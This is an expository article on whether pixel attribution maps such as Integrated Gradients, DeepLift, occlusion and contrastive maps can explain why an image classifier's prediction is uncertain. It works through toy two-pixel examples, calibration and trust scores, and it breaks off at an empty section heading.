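# Can feature attribution explain why an image classifier is unsure?

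## Classifier doubt and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and outputs a label such as "7" or "dress", along with numbers that indicate how reliable the label is. Feature attribution methods are the most common way to explain the label. They score each pixel by its contribution to the network's output, and the scores form an image called an attribution map. Researchers disagree about whether such a map can also explain why a label's numbers indicate low reliability.

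Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022), in *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*, give an example in which a handwriting-recognition network labels an image of an 8 as a 7. They calculate a monitoring score by comparing the network's internal representation of an image with those of training images. The score is 0.44 for this image and 0.95 for another 8 that the network labels correctly.

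A satisfying explanation of the 0.44 would have to identify something in the image that causes the doubt, perhaps a lower loop so thin that the 8 could be mistaken for a 7. It would also have to identify both competing classes, because pixels that favour 7 create doubt only if something else favours 8. Finally, it would have to distinguish a poor image from a gap in the network's training. A smudged 8 might be hard for anyone to read, but an 8 in an unfamiliar handwriting may be hard only for a network that wasn't trained on that style.

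### From raw scores to confidence and entropy

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw number for each class, called a logit. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the usual way of turning logits into probabilities, the softmax function. For a class $k$ with logit $z_k$ it gives

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest probability becomes the label, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

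Suppose only 7 and 8 are possible, with logits 2 and 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, so the probability of 7 is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73, and 8 gets the remaining 0.27. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here the entropy is 0.84 bits. The maximum for two classes is 1 bit, which occurs when the probabilities are equal. If the logit for 7 rises from 2 to 5, confidence increases to 0.98 and entropy drops to 0.13 bits.

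With two classes, confidence and entropy carry the same information, but with ten, predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. If a classifier assigns 0.5 to "7" and 0.5 to "8", the entropy is 1 bit. If it assigns 0.5 to "7" and spreads the rest evenly over the nine other digits, the entropy is about 2.6 bits. The first prediction is split between two candidates, while the second is closer to general uncertainty.

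Softmax probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12 and 11 produce the same probabilities as 2 and 1. If we loosely read logits as amounts of evidence, the probabilities can be the same whether the image has plenty of evidence for both digits or hardly any for either.

### Why high confidence can be wrong

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the deep networks of the time were poorly calibrated. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while that of a 5-layer network of a much older design was close to its accuracy.

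In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer image models on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and found that their confidence was too low rather than too high. For one of them, ConvNeXt, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.094. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number chosen on held-out images, cut the gap to 0.016. But this works only for images like those used to tune it. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling widened the gap for another model, EVA, by 0.034.

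Even a perfectly calibrated network can be confidently wrong about a single digit, because calibration is a property of averages. The network can label an 8 as a 7 with confidence 0.95, so long as about 95 in 100 predictions at that level are right. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) add in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that calibration methods typically do not change the ranking of a classifier's scores, so mistakes that rank above correct answers stay there.

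A more basic problem concerns inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a theorem about networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take almost any input and multiply it by larger and larger numbers. At some point it enters a last region and stays there. From then on each logit changes at its own steady rate, so the leading one pulls away from the others without limit, and softmax turns the growing gap into a confidence that approaches 1. (The theorem needs one mild condition, that no two classes have identical linear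 parts in a region.)

Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence in practice. Their digit network had a mean confidence of 0.991 on digits, 0.654 on pictures of clothing and 0.821 on handwritten letters. Although confidence fell, a threshold that accepted 95% of the digits also accepted 12% of the clothes and 37% of the letters. Some of those letters look like digits, as "o" looks like 0, but resemblance doesn't explain the clothes. Mean confidence was 1.000 on noise images that the researchers had adjusted to raise it.

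### Trust scores

For these reasons, people who monitor classifiers in use often calculate a separate trust score for each prediction. Bhaskhar and colleagues require that such a score work with a network already in use, help people understand why a prediction does or doesn't deserve trust, and lead to an action. A simple action is to keep the label if mistrust is below a threshold, and otherwise abstain or alert a human. Confidence and entropy can also serve as trust scores, and Bhaskhar and colleagues use both as baselines.

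To compute their trust score, Jiang and colleagues first discard the outliers among each class's training examples. For a new image, they then divide the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class. If the image of an 8 is at distance 4 from the 7s and distance 2 from the 8s, the label "7" gets a trust score of 0.5. A score below 1 means that another class is closer. The score beat the classifier's own confidence when the data had few or moderately many dimensions, but high-dimensional data proved harder, and the result depended on which internal representation was used to measure the distances. According to the theory, a low score indicates only that the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. The classifier may still be right, because even the best possible classifier errs where classes overlap.

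Later scores use more of the network's internal activity. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) compare the pattern of activity across several layers with the pattern typical of the predicted class. They still treat plain confidence as a strong baseline for catching misclassified images.

The explanation for a low score depends on which score is used. A confidence of 0.44 is low because the other classes received the remaining 0.56, while a trust score of 0.44 may be low because the image is far from the stored training examples. The logits may not reflect that distance.

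### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) explains the difference with a coin. The next toss remains unpredictable however many tosses one has seen, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. The coin's bias is also unknown at the start, but more tosses reveal it, so that uncertainty is epistemic. In classification, aleatoric uncertainty arises where classes overlap, and epistemic uncertainty arises where several models fit the training data but give different answers.

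Researchers commonly measure a classifier's uncertainty with an ensemble, meaning several networks or several random versions of one. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose two networks classify a figure that might be a 4 or a 9, and their total uncertainty is measured as the entropy of their averaged probabilities. If both give 0.5 to each digit, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one is certain of 4 and the other is certain of 9, the averages are still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. The entropy of the average therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) criticised work on detecting unfamiliar images for ignoring this confusion.

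The definitions are less settled than they look from the formulas. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the two terms, considers two models that are certain of opposite predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured as disagreement between the models, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain plausible, since only two do. Uncertainty also depends on the type of model. Sokol and colleagues show a point far from any training data that linear classifiers label with fairly high certainty, while more flexible, nonlinear ones are less certain.

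Aleatoric uncertainty is not always irreducible, and more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that an extra measurement can remove aleatoric uncertainty by separating classes that overlapped before. Young (2026) proved the second point with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden coin flip fixes the label of every input of type B, but the training data contain only inputs of type A, whose labels are pure noise. By the standard measure, the uncertainty about B is entirely epistemic, and it stays at one bit however many A's are added, because they reveal nothing about B. A single labelled B removes it. Similarly, a digit classifier won't learn about dresses from more images of digits.

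Young also proved that disagreement within an ensemble can reflect the training procedure instead of the true epistemic uncertainty. One kind of training shrinks the disagreement to zero while the uncertainty remains, and another makes it depend on the random starting weights, with its size set by a training parameter. An explanation of such disagreement may therefore describe an effect of training rather than the classifier's epistemic uncertainty.

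### Four causes of doubt

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the field uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many more than two ideas. Concrete causes are more useful for explaining why a classifier is unsure about a particular image, and four causes cover most of the cases that experiments use.

- Two classes resemble each other. *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (2022) gives the example of 4s that look like 9s. This is aleatoric uncertainty in its purest form.
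- Evidence is missing, as when the edge of the picture cuts off the lower half of a digit. Given the pixels, the uncertainty is aleatoric, but the full picture would remove it.
- The object is unfamiliar, or out of distribution. The digit network of Bhaskhar and colleagues labelled a dress "1", with a trust score of 0.21. This is epistemic uncertainty.
- The image is degraded by noise, blur or the like. Hekler and colleagues used 19 types of corruption at five strengths. Degradation hides evidence and also makes the picture unlike the training data, so it mixes both kinds of uncertainty.

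A single score may not respond to all four causes. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) found that scores based on softmax probabilities separated ambiguous digits well from ordinary ones. Several scores based on distance from the training data did not, though they detected unfamiliar or corrupted inputs well. It therefore helps to know which causes can lower a score before asking which pixels lowered it.

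### What an attribution map explains

An attribution map is always computed for one chosen output. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, writes the pixel scores as $R^c$, where $c$ is the class in question. A classifier for the ten digits therefore has ten maps for every image, and people usually look at the one for the winning class. Some methods compute the scores by altering parts of the image, and others use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. Many methods use the logit as the output, and the logit for 7 doesn't show how close the logit for 8 came.

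The chapter's examples show this limitation. A network labels a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound" with a probability of only 35%. Two methods highlight the dog and some areas around the book, and another highlights only the book. The book may have drawn probability away from "greyhound", but the maps can't show whether it did, because each one concerns only the greyhound score and not the remaining 65%. In another photograph, the network labels an octopus "eel" at 70%, and one of the clearer maps mostly highlights the animal, as one would hope to see if the label were correct. The maps also can't be checked against the pixels the network used, because nobody knows independently which ones those were.

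Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, distinguish explanations of a prediction from explanations of its uncertainty, and both from uncertainty in the explanation itself. For the misread 8 this gives three questions:

1. Why this class? Which pixels raised the score for 7?
2. Why this much doubt? Which pixels raised the entropy, or lowered the trust score?
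3. How sure are we of the explanation? Would the map look the same after retraining the network, or after a tiny change to the image?

Explaining a classifier's prediction does not necessarily explain its doubt, and neither does measuring how much its attribution map varies. A stable, accurate map for a prediction of 7 can leave the doubt unexplained, and maps can vary between training runs even when every run confidently predicts 7. In one special case, the variation between the maps of ensemble members also explains their disagreement, but this holds only for certain attribution methods.

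Researchers often check a map with a removal test, in which they blur or replace the highest-scored pixels and record how the model's output changes. If the map is meant to explain uncertainty, removing those pixels should quickly reduce the uncertainty, although these tests also have weaknesses.

Most of the experiments use four public collections of images:

- MNIST: handwritten digits from 0 to 9, in grey, 28 by 28 pixels.
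- Fashion-MNIST: ten classes of clothing, shoes and accessories in the same format, often used as unfamiliar objects for a digit classifier.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck.
- CelebA: about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with labels for attributes such as smiling.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how to explain a doubtful prediction. Bhaskhar and colleagues use an ordinary attribution map to detect doubt, reasoning that the highlighted pixels tend not to fit the class when trust is low. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, distrust such maps for uncertain predictions, because chance details of training, such as the random starting weights, then have a disproportionate effect on the explanation. Schiller and colleagues evaluate methods that attribute the uncertainty itself,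 rather than the prediction, to the pixels. Others use a different kind of explanation, such as the counterfactual images of Antorán and colleagues, which show a small, realistic change to the input that would make the classifier confident.

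## How four attribution methods score a confident and a doubtful input

People disagree about attribution maps partly because they compute them differently. They may choose to explain a logit or a probability, and most methods also compare the image with a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. Depending on these choices, four widely used methods (gradient magnitude, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift) can give very different maps for the same doubtful image.

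A classifier with only two pixels makes the differences easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the brightness of a pixel where only class A has a stroke, and $b$ the brightness of a pixel where only class B has one. The classifier computes a single logit for A against B and converts it to the probability of A:

$$z = 2a - 2b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the softmax function for two classes, with $z$ standing for the difference between their logits. Three inputs are enough for the comparison:

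- P has $a=2$ and $b=0$. Only A's stroke is present, so $z=4$ and the classifier is confident, with $p=0.982$.
- Q has $a=2$ and $b=2$. Both strokes are present and cancel, so $z=0$ and $p=0.5$.
- R has $a=0$ and $b=0$. The input is blank, and again $z=0$ and $p=0.5$.

Q and R have the same logit, probability and entropy, although Q contains conflicting evidence and R contains none. An attribution map would have to differ between them to explain the classifier's doubt.

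### Gradient magnitude

Gradient magnitude scores a pixel by how fast the output would change if the pixel's brightness changed slightly. For an output $S$ and a pixel $x_i$, the score is

$$R_i = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels, and the method needs no baseline. In *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, Abhishek and Kamath (2022) point out a major drawback, which is that taking the absolute value hides whether each pixel raises or lowers the output.

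In the example, the derivatives of the logit are 2 and −2 for every input, so P, Q and R all get the map (2, 2), even though one input is blank and another is confident.

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use two investments to explain the difference between local and global attribution. In their example, the final capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar would earn more in the second investment. But if someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first. They call the derivatives a local attribution and the contributions, $105,000 and $10,000, a global one. Gradient magnitude is local, and the other three methods are global.

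If the output is the probability instead of the logit, the derivatives change with the input:

$$\left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial b}\right| = 2\,p\,(1-p)$$

Both pixels now score 0.5 for Q and for R, but only about 0.035 for P. The map of the confident input, P, is therefore about 14 times fainter. This difference comes from the factor $p(1-p)$, which is the same for every pixel in an input, so a map's brightness adds no information about doubt beyond the probability itself. The difference also disappears if the software rescales each map to its own brightest pixel.

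### Saturation

The map for P is faint because the output has saturated, or flattened out, so small changes to the input hardly affect it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-pixel example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although only the pixel could have raised the output.

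Saturation can also occur inside a network, before any softmax. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced DeepLift in its present form, describes a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for each. Removing either one also leaves the output unchanged, because the other is enough to reach the cap, so a method that tests inputs one at a time would assign no importance to either.

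This problem probably affects confident predictions more than doubtful ones, at least when the output is a probability. Differences between the maps for a confident and a doubtful input can therefore reflect the shape of the softmax curve as much as the content of the two images.

### Occlusion

Occlusion covers part of the image and measures how much the output drops. If $x_{\setminus W}$ is the image with the window $W$ filled in, the score of the window is

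$$R_W = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus W})$$

The procedure moves the window across the image and runs the network again at each position. It needs no access to the network's internals, but it is slow, and the user has to choose the window's size and its fill, often grey or black.

With a window of one pixel and a fill value of zero, occlusion on the logit gives (4, 0) for P, (4, −4) for Q and (0, 0) for R, so it distinguishes conflicting evidence in Q from absent evidence in R. On the probability, covering $b$ in Q raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.982, so $b$ scores −0.482 and is the pixel that keeps the classifier from being confident in A. Covering $a$ lowers $p$ by the same amount, so $a$ scores 0.482.

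A window that covers both pixels, however, turns Q into R. The probability stays at 0.5, so the conflict gets a score of zero. On a photograph, Ancona and colleagues found that the size of the grey patch strongly influenced the map, which focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. For a doubtful image, a large window may cover the evidence for both classes at once, while a small one may cover too little of a stroke to change the probability.

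The individual scores also don't have to add up to the effect of covering everything. Take an input with $a=4$ and $b=2$, which has the same logit and confidence as P. Covering $a$ lowers $p$ by 0.964 and covering $b$ raises it by 0.018, so the scores sum to 0.946. But covering both lowers $p$ by only 0.482.

### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Integrated Gradients avoids the flat regions of the output by collecting gradients along a whole path. It starts at a baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$, and averages the gradient of the output over the journey. It then multiplies each pixel's average by how far the pixel has moved:

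$$R_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points along the path approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. With a black baseline, the path is the image fading in from black.

The method has the property of completeness, which means that the scores add up exactly to the change in output between the baseline and the image:

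$$\sum_i R_i = S(x) - S(x')$$

Completeness solves the saturation problem in the one-pixel example. The output goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at $x=2$, so the only pixel must get a score of 1. For the capped sum, Integrated Gradients gives each of the two inputs 0.5, since both contributed equally before the output reached the cap. Completeness also provides a practical check. If the sum of the scores differs noticeably from the change in output, the calculation used too few points.

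The gradient of the two-pixel classifier's logit is constant, so each pixel's score is its weight times its brightness. With a zero baseline, the scores are (4, 0) for P, (4, −4) for Q and (0, 0) for R, the same as with occlusion.

Completeness alone doesn't separate Q from R. Both have the same output as the baseline, so both maps must sum to zero. The maps differ in how they divide that sum, which completeness doesn't specify. For example, if a function outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to the smaller input. The Shapley method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs from their baseline to their actual values, attributes half to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one.

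Integrated Gradients is provably the only method of its kind that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that such proofs take the class of methods and the path as given, so the method still rests on assumptions.

### DeepLift with the Rescale rule

DeepLift also compares the image with a baseline, which it calls a reference, but it takes one large step instead of many small ones. First it runs both inputs through the network and records the activity of every unit. For each nonlinear unit, such as a ReLU or the final softmax or sigmoid, the Rescale rule then computes a multiplier, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input:

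$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{f(x)-f(x')}{x-x'}$$

For a weighted connection, the multiplier is the weight. DeepLift combines multipliers across layers the way backpropagation combines derivatives. It multiplies them along each path from a pixel to the output, then adds the products from all the paths. A pixel's score is its total multiplier times its difference from the baseline.

The example's logit contains no nonlinear unit, so DeepLift gives it the same scores as Integrated Gradients. For the probability, DeepLift needs a multiplier for the final step. From the baseline to P, the logit rises by 4 and the probability by 0.482, so the multiplier is 0.482 / 4, or about 0.12. Pixel $a$ has changed by 2 and has a weight of 2, so its score is 2 × 2 × (0.482 / 4) = 0.482. For Q, the logit hasn't changed, so the multiplier would be 0 / 0. Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient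 in such cases, which is 0.25 here, so Q gets (1, −1).

DeepLift and Integrated Gradients agree here because the classifier has a single nonlinear step after a weighted sum. Integrated Gradients uses the average slope of that step along a straight path, which equals the total rise divided by the total run, the ratio DeepLift uses. They also agree for fully linear models, and for ReLU networks without additive constants when the baseline is zero. In deeper networks DeepLift only approximates Integrated Gradients, because multiplying the average slopes of successive steps does not generally give the average of the slopes' product.

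Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that give the same output for every input. One computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ and the other computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. At $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLift gives the same scores in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second, so its scores depend on how the network is built as well as on what it computes.

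How much this matters in practice depends on the network. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods correlated very strongly on most tasks, so DeepLift can serve as a faster substitute. The exception was a text network that multiplies the activities of its units together, where DeepLift is not complete and its results were not meaningful.

### The maps compared

With a zero baseline, and a window of one pixel for occlusion, the scores for $(a, b)$ are as follows.

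| Output | Method | P, confident | Q, conflict | R, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Gradient magnitude | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Logit | Occlusion | (4, 0) | (4, −4) | (0, 0) |
| Logit | Integrated Gradients, DeepLift | (4, 0) | (4, −4) | (0, 0) |
| Probability | Gradient magnitude | (0.035, 0.035) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Probability | Occlusion | (0.482, 0) | (0.482, −0.482) | (0, 0) |
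| Probability | Integrated Gradients, DeepLift | (0.482, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

Gradient magnitude never separates Q from R. The other methods do, whichever output they use.

In the last row, pixel $a$ scores 0.482 in P, the confident input, and 1 in Q, the doubtful one, even though it is equally bright in both and the classifier gives it the same weight. Along the path to P, the evidence for A builds up and the probability curve flattens, so later increases in $a$ raise the probability less. Along the path to Q, $b$ cancels $a$ at every point, so the probability stays where the curve is steepest. Occlusion gives $a$ the same score in both inputs because it compares only the endpoints.

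Neither answer is wrong. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of these methods can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of pixels unless the model is effectively linear. One number per pixel cannot describe how pixels interact, and in a doubtful image, the interaction between evidence for different classes may be what one wants to know.

### Changing the baseline

Suppose now that the baseline is $(2, 2)$, with both strokes present, instead of blank. On the logit, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift give these scores:

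| Baseline | P, confident | Q, conflict | R, blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, −4) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 2) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (−4, 4) |

With the baseline changed, the map for Q, the conflicting input, is empty, and the blank input appears to contain a conflict. In P's map, all the credit has moved from the stroke that is present to the one that is absent. Under the old baseline, erasing both strokes from Q would also have emptied its map.

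Integrated Gradients and DeepLift scores include the factor $(x_i - x_i')$, the difference between a pixel and its baseline value. A pixel that equals its baseline therefore always scores zero, however much the network relies on it. With a black baseline, this applies to every black pixel. If a gap in the lower loop makes an 8 hard to recognise, both methods will give the gap a score of zero, and so will occlusion with a black window of one pixel. Ancona and colleagues describe the underlying problem as an ambiguity, because the baseline value is supposed to mean that information is missing but is also a valid pixel value.

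Their digit networks used another convention, with −1 for the background and 1 for the strokes. A baseline of zero is then mid-grey, so background pixels can get nonzero scores. For one image of a 0, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, which could well be evidence for a 0. Occluding one pixel at a time did not, perhaps because no single pixel there mattered much.

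*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tested the effect of such conventions on two digit networks. One received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other received the same images shifted to run from −1 to 0, with an adjustment that kept the predictions identical. Integrated Gradients gave the two networks different maps when the baseline was zero, because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. When the baseline was a black image in both, the shift did not affect the maps.

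Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero score and conveys a complete absence of signal. They suggest a black image, but acknowledge that an image of pure noise would also qualify. When the score is a probability and there are two classes, a baseline can't score near zero for both, because the probabilities sum to 1. The best option is then a neutral baseline that scores 0.5 for each class.

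Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against. For doubt, a confident input may be a sensible choice. With P as the baseline, Q gets the map (0, −4) and R gets (−4, 0). These scores identify the cause in each case. Q is less certain than P because B's stroke is present, and R is less certain because A's stroke is missing. A suitable confident reference is harder to find for real images, since a different picture of the same class will differ in many pixels that have nothing to do with the doubt.

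### Logit or probability

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain logits, because completeness requires the scores for a probability to sum to its change from the baseline, which limits what they can express. For example, a probability might have the logit $x_1 + x_2$, with a baseline of zero for both inputs. If $x_1=50$ and $x_2=0$, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and $x_1$ gets a score of about 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability again rises to almost 1, and each input gets about 0.25. The score of $x_1$ has halved, although its contribution to the logit has doubled.

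Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities over logits, because training adjusts the probabilities to match the labels and a single logit captures only part of an input's effect on that match. They make an exception for methods that rely on the gradient at one point, such as Grad-CAM, which can fail when the probability saturates. Grad-CAM weights the patterns in a late layer of the network by their gradients and sums them into a coarse map. Lerma and Lucas expect probabilities to be more robust for path methods such as Integrated Gradients.

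Tests have not settled which methods should be applied to probabilities and which to logits. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods related to Grad-CAM tended to do better on probabilities and path methods on logits, the opposite of what Lerma and Lucas advise.

Users may not know which output their software explains. According to Wang and Wang's *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Integrated Gradients was defined for probabilities, but many researchers apply it to logits because PyTorch models usually leave out the softmax step. In the example, the choice between logits and probabilities determines whether the stroke for A scores the same in P and Q or about twice as much in Q.

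### Explaining the gap between two classes

So far the logit $z$ has compared A with B, but real image classifiers have a separate logit for each class. Suppose the two-pixel classifier computes $z_A = 2a$ and $z_B = 2b$. The difference is still $2a - 2b$, so every probability stays the same. But with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients on $z_A$ gives (4, 0) for both P and Q. The maps for class A are identical even though the classifier gives A a probability of 98% for P and 50% for Q, because the evidence for B doesn't affect A's logit.

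The map can also be misleading. Adding $3b$ to both logits gives $z_A = 2a + 3b$ and $z_B = 5b$, which again leaves the difference and the probabilities unchanged. For Q, the map of $z_A$ becomes (4, 6), so the pixel that counts against A looks like the strongest evidence for it.

Srinivas and Fleuret (*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, 2020) made this argument in general form. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can give the gradient of a single logit any pattern. Lerma and Lucas add that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities but very different logit maps.

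Logit maps of ordinary networks often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this happens because a logit also reflects, as a by-product of training, how typical the image is of its class. In their experiments, gradients became more structured and explanatory when training strengthened this link, and less so when training weakened it. If they are right, a logit map may mostly show what makes a picture look like a bird, and much less what separates one species from another.

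An obvious remedy is to attribute the difference between two logits. The contrastive score of a pixel for class $t$ against its strongest rival $s$ is

$$R_i^{t-s} = R_i^t - R_i^s$$

where $R_i^t$ and $R_i^s$ are the pixel's ordinary scores for the two classes. For Q, subtracting B's map (0, 4) from A's map (4, 0) restores (4, −4). The subtraction also removes anything added to both logits, so the second version of the classifier gives the same result: (4, 6) minus (0, 10) is (4, −4). For gradient magnitude, one has to subtract the signed derivatives before taking the absolute value.

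Shrikumar and colleagues used such differences on handwritten digits in 2017. To turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6, they subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for 8, then erased the pixels with the highest positive differences, up to 157 pixels or a fifth of the image. They measured how far the odds moved from 8 towards the target. A version of DeepLift that treats positive and negative contributions separately did best, and replacing that rule with the Rescale rule made the results worse.

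Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, showed why a contrast is needed for photographs. They examined layer-wise relevance propagation, a method related to DeepLift that divides a logit among the units of each layer, working backwards to the pixels. For each image they made one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten randomly chosen classes, and all four were almost identical. They attribute this to the pattern of active and inactive units, which is the same for every class and largely determines which pixels can receive a score.

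One method takes the map for the target class, such as "zebra", and subtracts a map for everything else ("non-zebra"). This makes the maps specific to the class, but the method also sets all negative results to zero. For a doubtful prediction, that removes the pixels that favour the rival class, which are half of the explanation.

Wang and Wang keep the negative scores and compare the target with all other classes at once. Each rival counts in proportion to its probability:

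$$R_i^{\text{weighted}} = R_i^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s R_i^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

This turns out to be closely related to explaining the probability. Differentiating the softmax function gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t(1-p_t)\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the weighted contrast, and the factor in front is what made P's gradient map so faint. At a single image, the gradient of the probability therefore has the same pattern as the contrast and differs only in strength. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives a matching formula for Grad-CAM, where the map for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between pairs of logit maps. The relation is looser for Integrated Gradients because both the weights and the factor change along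 the path.

In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network labels a photograph of a black-footed albatross "northern fulmar" with a probability of 0.731 and gives the albatross 0.221. The ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the two species both highlight the bird. To test the albatross map, Wang and Wang blurred the pixels with negative scores, which should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell to 0.013. When they blurred the pixels with negative scores in the contrastive map, it rose to 0.835.

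The test was repeated on pictures from a collection of 200 bird species, limited to pictures where the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. Before any blurring, the second species' share of the top two species' combined probability averaged 0.290. The table shows this share after blurring everything except the pixels that a Grad-CAM map scored for the second species, or everything except those it scored against that species.

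| Pixels kept | Ordinary map | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|
| For the second species | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Against the second species | 0.418 | 0.137 |

With the ordinary map, blurring the pixels that counted against the second species helped it about as much as blurring those in its favour. Blurring may simply have made the network less sure which bird it was. Only the contrastive map separated the evidence for the two candidates.

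Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment with their own code and found much the same pattern, with shares of 0.759 and 0.199 for the contrastive map. But they could not reproduce the look of the maps. Theirs had far larger negative areas, presumably because Wang and Wang had not described how they drew the pictures. The numerical result therefore seems solid, but how a person would read one of these maps may depend on the colouring.

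Comparing only the two most probable classes leaves out information when a third is also plausible. The map for the first class against the second is the exact negative of the map for the second against the first, and neither includes the third. In one of Wang and Wang's pictures, the bird's head supported both the most probable species and the third, but it supported the third more strongly. The weighted contrast showed this difference, and the two-class contrast did not.

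The logit gap between the two highest-scoring digits can also be small at very different levels of uncertainty. It is zero when two digits have a probability of 0.5 each, and also when all ten have a probability of 0.1. A contrastive map can show which strokes favour 7 and which favour 8, but the other eight digits need separate comparisons.

The same subtraction works for units larger than pixels. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes the gap between two logits to visual concepts extracted automatically from the network, and sorts the concepts by whether they affect both classes, only one, or the two in opposite directions. For the two-pixel classifier with $z_A = 2a + 3b$ and $z_B = 5b$, this kind of sorting would show that $b$ raises both logits, which is not visible from the contrastive score of −4.

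## The case for reading doubt from an ordinary attribution map

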